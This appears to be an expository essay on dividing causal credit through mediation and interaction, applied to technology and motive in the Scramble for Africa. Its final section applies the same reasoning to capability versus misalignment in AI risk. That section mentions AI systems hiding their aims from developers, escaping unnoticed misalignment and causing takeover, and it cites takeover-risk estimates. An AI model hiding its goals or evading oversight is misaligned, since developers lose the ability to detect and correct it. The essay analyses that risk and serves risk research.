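If technology produces the motive, giving new technology to the powers that lack it would raise their average from 4 territories to 74. But if industrialisation produced both the technology and the motive, new technology would leave their motives unchanged. Only 20% of them would have a strong motive, so their average would rise to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. Technology's effect on them is therefore 70 territories under the first explanation and 22 under the second. A historian who knew only the two averages could not tell which explanation was right.

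### Direct and mediated effects

Lewontin gave an example of a gene that affects income entirely through other people's behaviour. The gene affects how the body processes tryptophan, an amino acid, and this changes skin pigment. Employers discriminate against people with darker skin, who earn less as a result. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success was heritable. The gene does lower income in that society, but it would have no effect on income if employers stopped discriminating.

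A mediated effect is the part of a cause's effect that works by changing another cause, called the mediator. The direct effect is the rest. The two can work in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevented some clots by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect on a group of women would depend on how likely they were to become pregnant, but its direct effect on the blood would not.

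An effect is direct or mediated only relative to a particular mediator. In Lewontin's example, discrimination is the mediator between the gene and income. Another of Pearl's examples is about sex discrimination in hiring. There the mediator is the applicant's qualifications, and discrimination is the direct effect. A court wants to know whether the employer would have treated the applicant differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. Any effect that sex had on the applicant's education is not the employer's doing.

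The instruction to keep everything else the same is ambiguous when the cause and the mediator interact. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, perhaps because the drug causes headaches. For this patient, the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at zero, the amount the patient takes without the drug, the drug has no direct effect. If we make the patient take aspirin with or without the drug, the drug has a direct effect. Pearl calls an effect "controlled" if we fix the mediator at a level we choose, and "natural" if we leave it at the level it would have had without the cause.

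For the rest of this section, we assume that new technology does produce ambition, so its total effect is 70 territories. Its controlled direct effect is 10 if we make every power's motive weak and 70 if we make every motive strong. To find the natural direct effect, we give the powers new technology but leave their motives as they would have been with the old technology, which means strong in 20% of cases. As calculated above, the average then rises from 4 to 26, so the natural direct effect is 22 and the mediated effect is the remaining 48.

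The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed this division in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it with the fraction of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks that does not pass through high blood pressure. In the colonial example, the corresponding fraction is 22 ÷ 70, or 31%, and the other 69% of technology's effect passes through motive.

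But we could just as well hold the motives at the level they reach with new technology, strong in 80% of cases. With old technology and those motives, the powers would annex 0.8 × 20 = 16 territories on average. The results are very different:

| Motives held fixed | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in 20% of cases, as with old technology | 26 − 4 = 22 | 74 − 26 = 48 |
| Strong in 80% of cases, as with new technology | 74 − 16 = 58 | 16 − 4 = 12 |

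In both rows, new technology gives a strong motive to an extra 60% of the powers. In the top row, those powers already have new weapons when they become ambitious, so each one's ambition adds 80 territories, and 0.6 × 80 = 48. In the bottom row, they still have old weapons, so each one's ambition adds only 20, and 0.6 × 20 = 12. The split depends on order, as in the previous section, because the interaction is credited to whichever change comes last.

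Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) explains that researchers traditionally calculated the mediated effect either by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect or by multiplying the cause's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. Without interaction, the effects are additive and both methods give the same answer. For example, if a power with both causes annexed 30 territories instead of 90, technology's total effect would be 22, its direct effect 10 and its mediated effect 12. In the original table, where the causes interact, subtracting a controlled direct effect gives a mediated effect of 60 or 0, and multiplying gives 12 or 48.

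### Dividing the effect into four parts

According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, studying mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate results when the same variable both mediates a cause's effect and interacts with the cause. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele therefore proposed dividing the effect into four parts, so that the part involving both mediation and interaction is counted on its own.

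To see where the parts come from, imagine 100 colonial powers, each with 100 territories to annex, and assume that new technology never makes a power less ambitious. Then 20 powers are ambitious with or without it, 60 become ambitious when they get it, and 20 never become ambitious.

| Type of power | Number | Annexes with old technology | Annexes with new technology | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
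| Ambitious anyway | 20 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Made ambitious by technology | 60 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Never ambitious | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The average increase is 70. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives formulas for the four parts of this increase. In the formulas, Y is the outcome and is followed by two numbers. The first is 1 for new technology and 0 for old, and the second is 1 for a strong motive and 0 for a weak one. M₀ is the proportion of powers with a strong motive under old technology, here 0.2, and M₁ is the proportion under new technology, here 0.8. I is the interaction, Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, which is 60.

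| Part of technology's effect | Formula | Territories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Interaction without mediation | I × M₀ | 60 × 0.2 = 12 |
| Interaction with mediation | I × (M₁ − M₀) | 60 × 0.6 = 36 |
| Purely mediated | (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |

The direct part is the 10 territories that new technology adds for every power, even an unambitious one. The powers that were ambitious anyway gain another 60 each, because the new weapons make their ambition far more effective. Averaged over all 100 powers, this extra gain is 12 territories.

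The other two parts come from the 60 powers that technology made ambitious. Each gains 20 territories that its new ambition would have won even with old weapons, which gives the purely mediated 12. Each also gains another 60 territories that required both the ambition and the new weapons, which gives the 36.

Technology accounts for all 36 territories, but only because it both supplied the weapons and aroused the ambition. If the weapons had arrived without making anyone more ambitious, technology's effect would have been 48 territories smaller. If they had aroused the ambition but failed to work, the effect would have been 58 smaller. These losses add up to 106, which exceeds the whole effect by 36 because both losses include the same 36 territories. Those territories can't be attributed to the weapons' usefulness alone or to the ambition alone. The two mediated effects calculated earlier,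 48 and 12, differ only because the first includes these 36 and the second doesn't.

Medicine has clearer examples of the difference between the 36 annexations and the 12 that were purely mediated. Ikram and VanderWeele describe how stomach acid can inflame the gullet, which can lead to cancer. This is interaction with mediation because, in their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the acid stops, so it leads to cancer only while the acid continues. Radiation is an example of pure mediation, because a high dose can permanently damage the testes or ovaries and cause infertility long after the radiation has stopped. In the colonial example, the purely mediated annexations are those that a power would still have made if its new weapons had made it ambitious and it had then lost them.

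The strangest example is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and in each group one adult turns into a female. The males' whole effect on the number of offspring combines mediation, because the female comes from the males, with interaction, because she needs a male to reproduce. It would be silly to ask how many of the young were due to the males as fathers and how many to the males as the source of the female.

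We could still divide the 36 equally, as the Shapley value divides an interaction. The direct effect would then be 40 and the mediated effect 30. But this has no better basis than dividing the original 60 equally between technology and motive.

Even the four-way division depends on a choice of baseline. The direct part is 10 because we measured it with a weak motive. With a strong motive, it would be 70, and the interaction without mediation would be −48. These two parts would still total 22, and the other two would stay the same.

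The four percentages are shares of technology's effect, not of the credit for the annexations. If 69% of technology's effect is mediated by motive, it doesn't follow that motive's share of the outcome is 69%, because technology also caused those annexations, by changing motive.

Measuring the parts is harder than defining them. To find the natural direct effect of a drug, we would need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without the drug. We can't learn this from an experiment, because nobody can observe the same patient treated and untreated at the same time. Researchers can estimate the average for a group only by making assumptions, including that they have accounted for everything else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Similarly, a historian would have to know how ambitious the powers with machine guns would have been without those guns.

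Naimi and colleagues (2014) suggest that controlled direct effects may be more useful for questions about public health. A controlled direct effect is what a cause would do if we set the mediator at a particular level, as a policy might. But some practical decisions depend on natural effects, as Pearl pointed out in 2001. A company that wants to stop its drug from causing headaches needs to know whether the drug will still work when patients take only the aspirin they would have taken anyway. Similarly, someone who asks what Europeans would have done with their new weapons if the weapons had not made them more ambitious is asking about the 22, even though it is difficult to estimate.

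### Underlying and proximate causes

Historians sometimes give an underlying cause more credit than the later (proximate) cause it produced. In explaining the fall of Rome, for example, A. H. M. Jones gave barbarian invasions priority over internal decay, the other main candidate, arguing that the invasions had partly caused the decay.

Northcott objects that an earlier link in a chain of causes isn't necessarily stronger. To simplify Jones's case, suppose the invasions brought Rome down only by causing decay, and nothing else would have caused the decay. Then Rome would have survived without the invasions, and also if the invasions had come but the decay had not, so the two causes are equally strong. If civil wars might have caused the decay anyway, the invasions would be the weaker cause, since removing them might not have saved Rome.

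Jones's principle also has no natural stopping point. If technology should get more credit than the ambition it encouraged, then by the same reasoning industrialisation should get more credit than technology, and whatever produced industrialisation should get more still.

Northcott does treat earlier and later causes differently in one respect. When we calculate a later cause's strength, the background includes whatever the earlier cause has already done, but when we calculate the earlier cause's strength, we have to let the later one change because it has not happened yet. For a power that technology made ambitious, technology therefore has a strength of 90 and motive a strength of 80. For a power that was ambitious anyway, technology has a strength of 70 and motive a strength of 80. Technology is stronger only for powers that would not otherwise have wanted colonies, because there it has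 two routes to the outcome. Coming earlier would not by itself give a cause this advantage.

The case for calling the underlying cause more important is stronger over a long period. Northcott discusses the Marxist view that economic change drives history and that ideas are only a symptom of it. Suppose that as the middle class grows richer, it comes to believe in political rights, which leads to democratic reform. In the short run, a change in ideology would affect reform more than a change in wealth, because wealth takes time to influence what people believe. In the long run, a change in wealth would have the larger effect, because new beliefs would eventually fade if people's wealth stayed the same.

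For example, if a government with no interest in colonies took office in the colonial power that annexes 90 territories, the power would at first annex only 10, a difference of 80. But if it keeps its new technology, later governments may want colonies again. Motives are usually strong in 80% of cases with the new technology. Once they return to that level, the expected number of annexations is 74, only 16 fewer than without the change of government.

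If the power lost its new technology instead, it would annex 20 territories while its motive remained strong, which is 70 fewer. Once its motive had adjusted as well, it would be expected to annex 4, which is 86 fewer.

| | Difference made by technology | Difference made by motive |
|---|---|---|
| Before motive adjusts | 70 | 80 |
| After motive adjusts | 86 | 16 |

So the ranking can depend on how long we wait before measuring the outcome. The long-run figures favour technology because, in this example, a change of motive doesn't last unless the technology changes too. Whether those figures apply to the Scramble depends on how quickly governments' ambitions changed with their weapons. Most of the land changed hands in about 14 years, so a government that lost interest in 1884 might have become interested again too late to annex much.

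The argument also assumes that technology determines motive and not the reverse. If ambitious states soon replace any weapons they lose, a change in technology won't last either, and neither cause underlies the other. We can still order particular events, such as the weapons of 1870, the ambitions of 1880 and the weapons of 1890, and ask how much of the effect of the 1870 weapons came through the ambitions of 1880. But a historian who started with the ambitions of 1860 would call motive the underlying cause of the same annexations.

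## How much of the Scramble was due to technology

Historians have argued about the causes of the Scramble for more than a century, but they rarely state technology's part in it as a percentage. They say that technology was necessary, that one motive mattered more than another, or that some change explains why the partition came when it did. Many of these claims are compatible because the historians were comparing the Scramble with different things.

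### What historians have claimed

Headrick made the case for technology in a 1979 article and a 1981 book, *The Tools of Empire*. He recalls in *Imperialism and Technology* that he thought the case needed making because historians had written at length about what explorers, missionaries, merchants and politicians wanted, but most took it for granted that these people had the means to get it. A few mentioned a "power advantage" without looking into it, and others thought the issue too trivial to mention.

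In Northcott's terms, the earlier historians had left technology in the background. That is reasonable when explaining why a government that already had steamboats and rifles decided to use them in Africa, but it is a mistake when explaining why Europeans could conquer the interior at all.

Headrick's original claim was modest. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of the 1979 article, he accepted that motives were important and added that technology also mattered, because it let Europeans conquer vast areas rapidly. According to Menrva Books' summary of the 1981 book, Headrick argued that technology sped up expansion, reduced the money and lives it required, and opened up places far from any coast. Neither version gives technology a share of the conquest or ranks it above motive.

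Headrick wrote in 2010 that historians widely recognised technology as a "necessary, if not sufficient" explanation for the imperialism of this period in Africa and Asia. Motive could be necessary too, so this doesn't rank technology above motive either. By Headrick's own account, the British conquered India through tactics and organisation more than weapons, and the French conquered Algeria, beginning in 1830, at very great cost. The new technology was therefore necessary at most for conquest on the scale and at the speed of the Scramble, not for conquest as such.

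A reviewer in Connections, an online history journal, concludes that Headrick's 1981 and 2010 books are complementary, although the later one seems at first to undermine the earlier by describing so many failures of superior technology. That conclusion seems right. The earlier book explains why Europeans succeeded in the nineteenth century where they had failed before. Much of the later one explains why some well-armed invaders succeeded and others didn't, and superior weapons can't explain that difference if both groups had them.

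When historians of the Scramble rank causes, they usually rank motives against other motives. Macmillan's *Causes of the New Imperialism*, part of a textbook, calls the depression that began in 1873 "arguably the single most important spark". In 1961 Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that Britain took African territory mainly to protect its route to Asia rather than for African trade. Koponen (1993), in *The Partition of Africa*, answers that India was vital to the British economy, so a strategy for protecting the route to India was partly economic. Settling this dispute would not show whether all these motives together mattered more than guns and quinine.

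Koponen thinks the causes must be "weighted and ranked", but he ends without giving any weights. He says the partition could hardly have happened without the economic pressures and political rivalry that industrial capitalism created. He also says the map would have looked different without the traders, explorers and officers who acted on the spot. The first claim explains why there was a partition and the second explains why it produced these particular colonies, so they don't compete.

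The same distinction resolves part of the dispute over whether the causes lay in Europe or in Africa. Reid reports that the historian Anthony Atmore attributed the partition to shifts of power and trade among European states, not to changes within Africa. Koponen explains that historians of the opposing school assume any great power wants to expand, and ask why it expanded into a particular place at a particular time. Atmore could be right about why Africa was partitioned, and the other school about why the British annexed Yoruba territory, in present-day Nigeria, in the 1890s.

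Other disagreements are about facts, and specifying the contrast doesn't resolve them. Robinson and Gallagher thought that Britain's occupation of Egypt in 1882 set off a chain reaction that led to the partition. Koponen objects that the scramble was already well under way by then. Leopold had launched his African venture in 1876, and the French had begun to advance inland from Senegal in 1879.

### Four contrasts

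If the question is why Europeans conquered Africa instead of leaving most of it independent, the new technology and the strong motives both have a large causal strength. Removing either one would probably have prevented most of the conquest, but some would still have happened. Algeria fell to an army with older weapons, and some officers at remote outposts attacked their neighbours whether or not their governments wanted more land. The evidence isn't precise enough to show which cause was stronger.

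The historian David Fieldhouse asked, more narrowly, why the critical period came in the thirty years after 1880. To answer this, we have to separate the technologies, because they arrived at different times. Steamboats and quinine were already in use in the 1850s, so they alone can't explain why the partition came three decades later. Guns are a better candidate. *Imperialism and War Technology* describes how percussion caps, rifled barrels and better bullets perfected the muzzle-loader before breech-loaders and finally the Maxim gun replaced it. But Hiram Maxim did not build his gun until 1884, so it may help explain the speed of later campaigns but not why Leopold and the French began when they did.

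Motives changed over the same decades. OER Project's *Industrial Imperialism, the “New” Imperialism* notes that a British parliamentary committee recommended withdrawing from some colonies in 1865, and that by the 1880s Britain was rapidly acquiring more. The change was less sharp than this suggests, since Britain's West African settlements were growing even while the committee sat. But Germany had become a united and ambitious power in 1871, and the depression had made governments anxious about markets. Politicians in Britain and Germany were alarmed when France and Portugal tried to extend their high tariffs to parts of Africa.

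One French project lets us compare the two periods with the same country and goal. *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* describes how Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, proposed in the 1850s to link Senegal, Algeria and the cities of the middle Niger. France put the plan on hold in the mid-1860s, when it was fighting in Mexico and Indochina and the cost of invading West Africa looked too high. Between 1876 and 1879 the government prepared its decision to go ahead.

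In the 1870s, after losing a war to Germany, the French wanted to restore their national standing, and their trade with the Senegal region had grown. Innovations in transport, weapons and medicine had also been making conquest easier. So even in this unusually close comparison, both motive and capability changed. The French clearly had some motive in the 1850s, but we can't tell whether their stronger motive in the 1870s would have been enough without those innovations.

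Technology's role is clearest when we take the wish to conquer as given and ask why the conquest was quick and cheap. Headrick credits the revolution in firearms with making expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid", and the Algerian war gives a rough idea of how slow and costly it might have been otherwise.

Even here, other things besides weapons mattered. African armies usually attacked, which was a major reason for their defeats according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, because the new guns favoured defenders. Guerrillas were much harder to beat. The French also had to fight longer and harder than the British in West Africa, and since both were industrial powers, technology is unlikely to be the main reason.

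Technology explains least about why Europeans annexed territory instead of controlling it informally, through trade and treaties. Koponen quotes the British prime minister Lord Salisbury, who recalled in 1890 that Britain had once dominated much of Africa "without being put to the inconvenience of protectorates or anything of that sort". A gunboat could enforce either a trade treaty or an annexation. But rivals had begun claiming land and shutting out foreign traders, so Britain and Germany claimed land to keep markets open. On Robinson and Gallagher's account, some of Britain's African trading partners had also become unreliable.

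Britain and Germany still hoped to avoid governing, so they chartered private companies to run the new territories at the companies' own expense. But the companies couldn't cope with African resistance or develop the resources they wanted to exploit, and governments had to take over. Technology did contribute indirectly through the railways. A railway needs secure rights to land, which gave Europeans a reason to want formal control of the places where they planned to build one.

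### How far history fills the four cells

The Scramble fills only one cell of the four-number table. For the other three, history provides only approximate substitutes.

Portugal's early ventures in Africa seem to be a case of strong motive and old technology. The Portuguese were building an empire around the Indian Ocean in the sixteenth century, but they failed to repeat in Africa what the Spaniards had done in the Americas. Headrick thinks disease explains the failure better than technology does. This suggests that ambition couldn't overcome malaria without something like quinine, but it offers little evidence about how much guns mattered. It also doesn't show what France or Germany, with their wealth and populations of the 1880s, could have done with the equipment of 1830.

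A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 is closer in time, but its purpose was to sign treaties against slavery and look for plantation land. It failed completely, and disease killed more than half of the Europeans on some journeys of this period. Because the organisers weren't trying to conquer anything, the failure doesn't show what a determined invasion would have achieved. Algeria was a determined invasion and it succeeded, though outside the tropics. The number in this cell is therefore probably well below the actual outcome, but it isn't zero.

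The period from about 1850 to 1875 is the closest example of new technology with a weak motive. Europeans had steamboats and quinine but took little territory, though Britain annexed Lagos in 1861 and France built forts to protect its trade around Senegal. This is good evidence that better transport and medicine did not lead to partition by themselves. But Europeans didn't yet have the guns of the 1880s, and Faidherbe's plan shows that some were already ambitious, so we can't use this period to estimate what a reluctant government with machine guns would have done.

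Ethiopia is a clearer example of capability without the motive to annex. Tewodros, who reunified the country in the mid-nineteenth century, acquired many modern or nearly modern firearms and then provoked a war with Britain. In 1868 a British army defeated him and left. Britain could evidently beat a strong African state and didn't want to keep the territory. But holding Ethiopia would have been much harder than winning one campaign, so we can't conclude that it stayed independent only because Britain lacked interest.

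The Scramble is the case with new technology and strong motives, so that cell needs no substitute. The remaining cell, with old technology and weak motives, resembles conditions around 1800, when Europeans mostly kept to coastal trading posts.

Italy's defeat at Adwa in 1896 is harder to place in the table. Italy had modern weapons and wanted an empire, and by the table's figures such an invader should usually succeed. But the Ethiopians had modern weapons too, and their emperor, Menelik, was building an empire of his own. An invader's capability always depends on what the defender can do, so if "new technology" means a lead over the defender, Italy belongs closer to the row for old technology.

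Adwa is therefore strong evidence that modern guns did not guarantee victory, but much weaker evidence about what Britain or France would have taken without a technical lead, because Italy had other problems. Reid describes Italy as a weak and disorganised opponent, and the review in Connections cites Ethiopia as a case where overconfident attackers wasted their advantage.

### What the trade figures divide

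Some numbers about the Scramble look like shares. *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* uses a new set of trade records to explain why the purchasing power of West Africa's exports grew between 1853 and 1885. Purchasing power here means the quantity of imported goods that Africans could buy with their exports. Better prices account for 55% of the growth in French West Africa and 32% in British West Africa, and larger volumes account for the rest.

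These really are shares. Purchasing power is the volume of exports multiplied by their price and divided by the price of imports, so the growth rates add up when we take logarithms. For French West Africa, in percent per year,

2.23 (volume) + 1.67 (export prices) + 1.06 (cheaper imports) = 4.96

The last two figures make up the 55%. But the shares don't show how much the trade would have grown without the better prices. The article describes the rising volumes of this period as a response to those prices, so some of the growth credited to volume was also an effect of price.

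More importantly, the outcome is trade, not territory, so it would be a serious misreading to say that commerce was responsible for 55% of the French conquest. The article states that it does not try to explain the whole Scramble by trade, and it lists prestige, European tensions, religious zeal and African politics among the other causes. According to the article, nobody can formally test whether the French would have found enough political support for an invasion without the boom in prices.

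The trade records are more useful for explaining why France, rather than Britain, led the way into the West African interior. In the 1870s and 1880s West Africa supplied 9% to 15% of the exports from France's colonial possessions, but only a little over 1% of those from Britain's. Both countries had steamers, quinine and modern rifles, so their technology hardly differed, but their commercial motives differed a great deal. This supports an explanation based on motive, though France also had a recent defeat to make up for and a colony in Algeria to connect with.

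The article's wider argument is that the falling cost of conquest and the rising value of trade narrowed the gap between what colonies cost and what they were worth. We can use this idea to see how the interaction in the four-number table might arise. Suppose each territory is worth 5 to a power with a weak motive and 10 to one with a strong motive, and that the power annexes a territory whenever it is worth more than it costs. The costs are again invented:

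| Number of territories | Cost with old technology | Cost with new technology | What annexation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4 | New technology |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | Strong motive |
| 60 | 15 | 7 | Both |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | Neither is enough, even together |

These costs reproduce the original table's counts of 0, 10, 20 and 90 annexations. They also put the effects of technology and motive in the same unit. For each of the 60 territories that require both, the power goes from an expected loss of 10 to an expected gain of 3, an improvement of 13. Technology contributes 8 of this by cutting the cost, and motive contributes 5 by raising the value. Their shares are 62% and 38%, whichever change comes first.

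We can therefore say, at least in principle, how much of the improvement in the balance was due to technology, but that share isn't technology's share of the conquest. For each of the 20 territories in the second row, technology contributes 2 to an improvement of 7, or 29%, even though a strongly motivated power would have annexed the territory without it. As with Northcott's two bolts of lightning, we can divide the inputs into shares, but we can't divide the annexation, because it either happens or it doesn't.

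Nobody has the figures to make this calculation for the real Scramble. Koponen finds that ministers thought about power, prestige and war more than about profit, and they didn't put a price on prestige. They also knew very little about the interior and acted on what might be there. Bismarck and the British foreign secretary Lord Rosebery both spoke of "pegging out claims", a phrase from mining. We can't infer what these men thought colonies were worth from what the colonies later turned out to be worth.

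### African politics

A table with only European technology and European motive treats Africa as fixed. Reid mainly objects that Africa was changing quickly, often violently, and that Europeans succeeded by joining struggles that Africans had begun. In Buganda, for example, a civil war between 1888 and 1890 gave a British company the chance to intervene. Other African states were expanding, breaking up or reorganising their armies, partly in response to world trade.

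The comparison between the 1850s and the 1880s is weaker because the African states that Europeans faced, and the allies they could find, changed along with technology and motive. A historian may credit better rifles with a later success that was due to a civil war. The causes also affected each other, because the new kinds of African warfare usually relied on imported guns.

Reid's evidence also shows that many of the soldiers on the European side were African. This complicates the argument that Headrick's defenders can make from the tiny European forces that defeated huge armies. The French recruited heavily among people whom earlier wars had displaced, and the Force Publique, the army of Leopold's Congo state, took in displaced and formerly enslaved people. Even Italy's army at Adwa included many Eritreans. A victory by a few hundred Europeans with machine guns and thousands of African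 soldiers doesn't show what the Europeans could have done without those soldiers.

Reid goes further and says that empire in Africa was "entirely contingent upon local partners and manpower". He is claiming that local partners were necessary, as Headrick claims that technology was, and both can be true. Reid also suggests that Europe's armed supremacy may be something of a myth, extending an argument that J. C. Sharman made about earlier centuries. This seems too strong for the 1890s. Reid himself says that Europeans had far greater material power than most African societies, and African rulers would have had less reason to seek European allies who brought no useful weapons.

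African politics would be hard to add to the table as a third cause running from weak to strong, because either weakness or strength could lead to conquest. The historian A. G. Hopkins argued that the change from exporting slaves to exporting palm oil weakened Yoruba rulers and led to wars, which drew the British in. Gareth Austin argued that Asante, in present-day Ghana, made the same change fairly successfully, and that the British removed the state because its strength stood in the way of free trade. Reid accordingly writes in the article's abstract that no single theory can apply to the whole continent.

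The publisher's description of Reid's later book (London Review Bookshop, *The African Revolution*) calls the Scramble "as much" the culmination of African dynamics as of European expansion, which a reader could take to mean half each. Reid himself says that we cannot understand the Scramble without understanding Africa's nineteenth century (University of Oxford, *The African Revolution*). His is the better claim, and his evidence supports it without any division into halves.

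### How much the evidence supports

Europeans would almost certainly not have taken most of tropical Africa in the 1880s and 1890s with the medicine, boats and guns of 1830. Earlier expeditions had failed repeatedly, and governments that wanted more territory had balked at the cost. Recruiting African soldiers would have exposed fewer Europeans to malaria, but European officers, traders and administrators would still have died in large numbers. European-led forces would also have had little advantage in weapons over African armies.

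This justifies saying that most of the conquest depended on technology. "Most" here refers to the difference made by having the technology of the 1880s rather than that of 1830, so most of the conquest may also have depended on motive. The claim is weaker if we compare the 1880s with 1870, when Europeans already had quinine, steamboats and some breech-loading rifles. Many of the weapons introduced after 1870 made conquest faster and cheaper, but we don't know how much territory a determined government would have left unconquered without them.

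The evidence supports ranking technology against motive for particular outcomes of the Scramble, but not for the Scramble as a whole. Technology probably did more than any change in motive to make the campaigns quick and cheap, while rivalry and trade did more to turn informal influence into annexation.

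## Whether capability or misalignment is the main driver of AI risk

Writers on AI risk can seem to disagree about the main cause when they are answering different questions. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks". Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) write in *Propensity Inference* that misalignment "centrally" affects how likely people are to lose control of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, deny that more capable AI simply means greater danger. All three claims could be true, because none ranks capability against misalignment or assigns either a share of the risk.

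Someone who does call one of them the main driver could mean that it

- accounts for the larger share of the risk,
- would lower the risk more if we reduced it,
- explains a particular incident, in which a system either wasn't good enough or had the wrong aim,
- explains why some AI models, or some years, are more dangerous than others, or
- explains why forecasters disagree about the risk.

The answer also depends on which risk we mean. "Misalignment risk" is the risk that misaligned systems will do harm, so misalignment is by definition a necessary cause of it. This doesn't settle what drives AI risk in general, which also includes misuse. When people misuse AI, the motive is theirs, and the system may do exactly what they ask. Grey and Segerie also count systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which could arise even if no system behaved badly.

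The line between misuse and misalignment is blurry. Most developers intend their systems to refuse to help criminals, so a system that helps one is misaligned in the sense used here. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that the line will blur further as AI systems become agents, because misusing an agent will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own, and its actions may then look just like those of a misaligned agent.

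### Shares of the risk

If we again measure capability and propensity as probabilities, the risk is their product. All of the risk depends on both, so multiplying them doesn't tell us how much is due to each. The Shapley rule would produce percentages, but only by splitting the interaction equally, and the log rule would do so only by choosing a baseline.

Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Technical Pathway Decomposition* attributes 45% of total technical risk to "accident risks", which include an AI system hiding its real aims from its developers. This is a share for one type of risk, like the share of deaths due to heart disease. We can divide risk by type if each harm belongs to only one type, though Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several. The other 55% is not the share due to capability, because an incapable system could not cause the accidents either.

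Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, come closer to a division by cause. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable organisations. In each model, the expected damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage a successful attack does. The estimates for one scenario came from nine security experts, and the rest came from language models simulating experts.

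Murray and colleagues then compared the expected damage with and without attackers using AI. The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They divided the change among the factors using Shapley values on a log scale, which for a product are the same as log shares. The factor that contributed most in one scenario was sometimes unimportant in another, and the frequency of attacks was never the largest contributor.

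The percentages are harder to interpret because some factors fell. Murray and colleagues divide each factor's contribution by the sum of all contributions, ignoring minus signs in the sum. If one factor doubled and another halved, their shares would be 50% and −50%, although the risk had not changed.

The study describes its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even precise numbers would not settle whether capability or misalignment matters more, because the study has no separate term for misalignment. All four factors changed because attackers had better tools, so the study divides the effect of capability among the routes by which capability does harm.

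### How much each reduction would achieve

We can get a more useful answer from the product by asking what would happen if we lowered one of the causes. Call capability C and propensity P, so that the risk is CP. If one policy reduces capability by a proportion a, and another reduces propensity by a proportion b, the amounts of risk they remove are

- limiting capability: CP − (1 − a)CP = aCP
- improving alignment: CP − (1 − b)CP = bCP

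Dividing one policy's effect by the other's cancels C and P and leaves a ÷ b, the ratio of their proportional reductions. We can therefore compare the policies without knowing how capable or how misaligned the system was to begin with.

Suppose one policy halves capability and another cuts propensity by 90%:

| Policy | Risk removed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Halve capability | 50% | 50% |
| Cut propensity by 90% | 90% | 10% |
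| Do both | 95% | 5% |

The separate reductions add up to 140% because either policy alone would prevent some of the same harms. If we have already cut propensity, halving capability removes only another 5% of the original risk, which is half of what was left.

In this model, reducing either cause by 1% lowers the risk by 1%, so neither is inherently the bigger driver. One policy is better than another only if it achieves a larger proportional reduction, or the same reduction at a lower cost.

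We can also compare how strongly capability and misalignment affect risk, but only if the changes we consider in each are comparable. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives rough guesses of the risk when a developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI systems that tripled the pace of AI research would pose a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that sped up research tenfold, and 25% for systems that could do all of it.

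On these guesses, fully automated research adds 24.75 percentage points of risk compared with a threefold speed-up, and removing all misalignment from the most capable systems would remove the whole 25 points. We can't use these figures to rank misalignment as the slightly stronger cause, because they compare capability with a realistic lower level but misalignment with zero, which removes all misalignment risk by definition.

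### Where the multiplication fails

The calculation assumes that changing capability would not change propensity, but Redwood Research thinks it would. In its view, systems that can do more hidden reasoning are more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing. People will also use capable systems more, supervise them less and give them more access. And if a system tries to do harm, greater capability makes it more likely to succeed.

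If all of this is right, limiting capability also affects the other factors. Suppose that halving capability also lowered propensity by 20% and gave the system 30% fewer opportunities. The remaining risk would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% of the original, so the policy would remove 72% of the risk instead of 50%. Part of capability's effect would then be mediated by propensity.

Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally to multiplying every factor together, because the risk would then be zero whenever any factor was zero. A system with no direct access to the outside world can still cause harm if people act on what it writes, and people can misuse a system that has little autonomy. They instead keep the variables separate and give each pathway to catastrophe its own list of variables. Misalignment appears in the list for systems acting on their own but not in the list for misuse, while capability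 appears in both. They assign no numbers, so their framework can't rank the causes, but it shows that a single product leaves some pathways out.

Including misuse can change which of the two policies removes more risk. Suppose that half of the risk comes from misuse and half from misalignment, and that halving capability halves both. Limiting capability still removes 50% of the total, but cutting the propensity of misaligned systems by 90% now removes only 45%. With these reductions, limiting capability removes more risk whenever misuse makes up more than about 44% of the total.

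"Halving capability" here means halving the probability that a system is able to do the harm, not halving its size or its test scores. Redwood Research guesses that the risk is 20 times as high for systems that speed up research tenfold as for systems that speed it up threefold. A modest limit on general ability could therefore remove most of a risk if it stopped systems just short of what the harm requires, or almost none if they were already far beyond that point.

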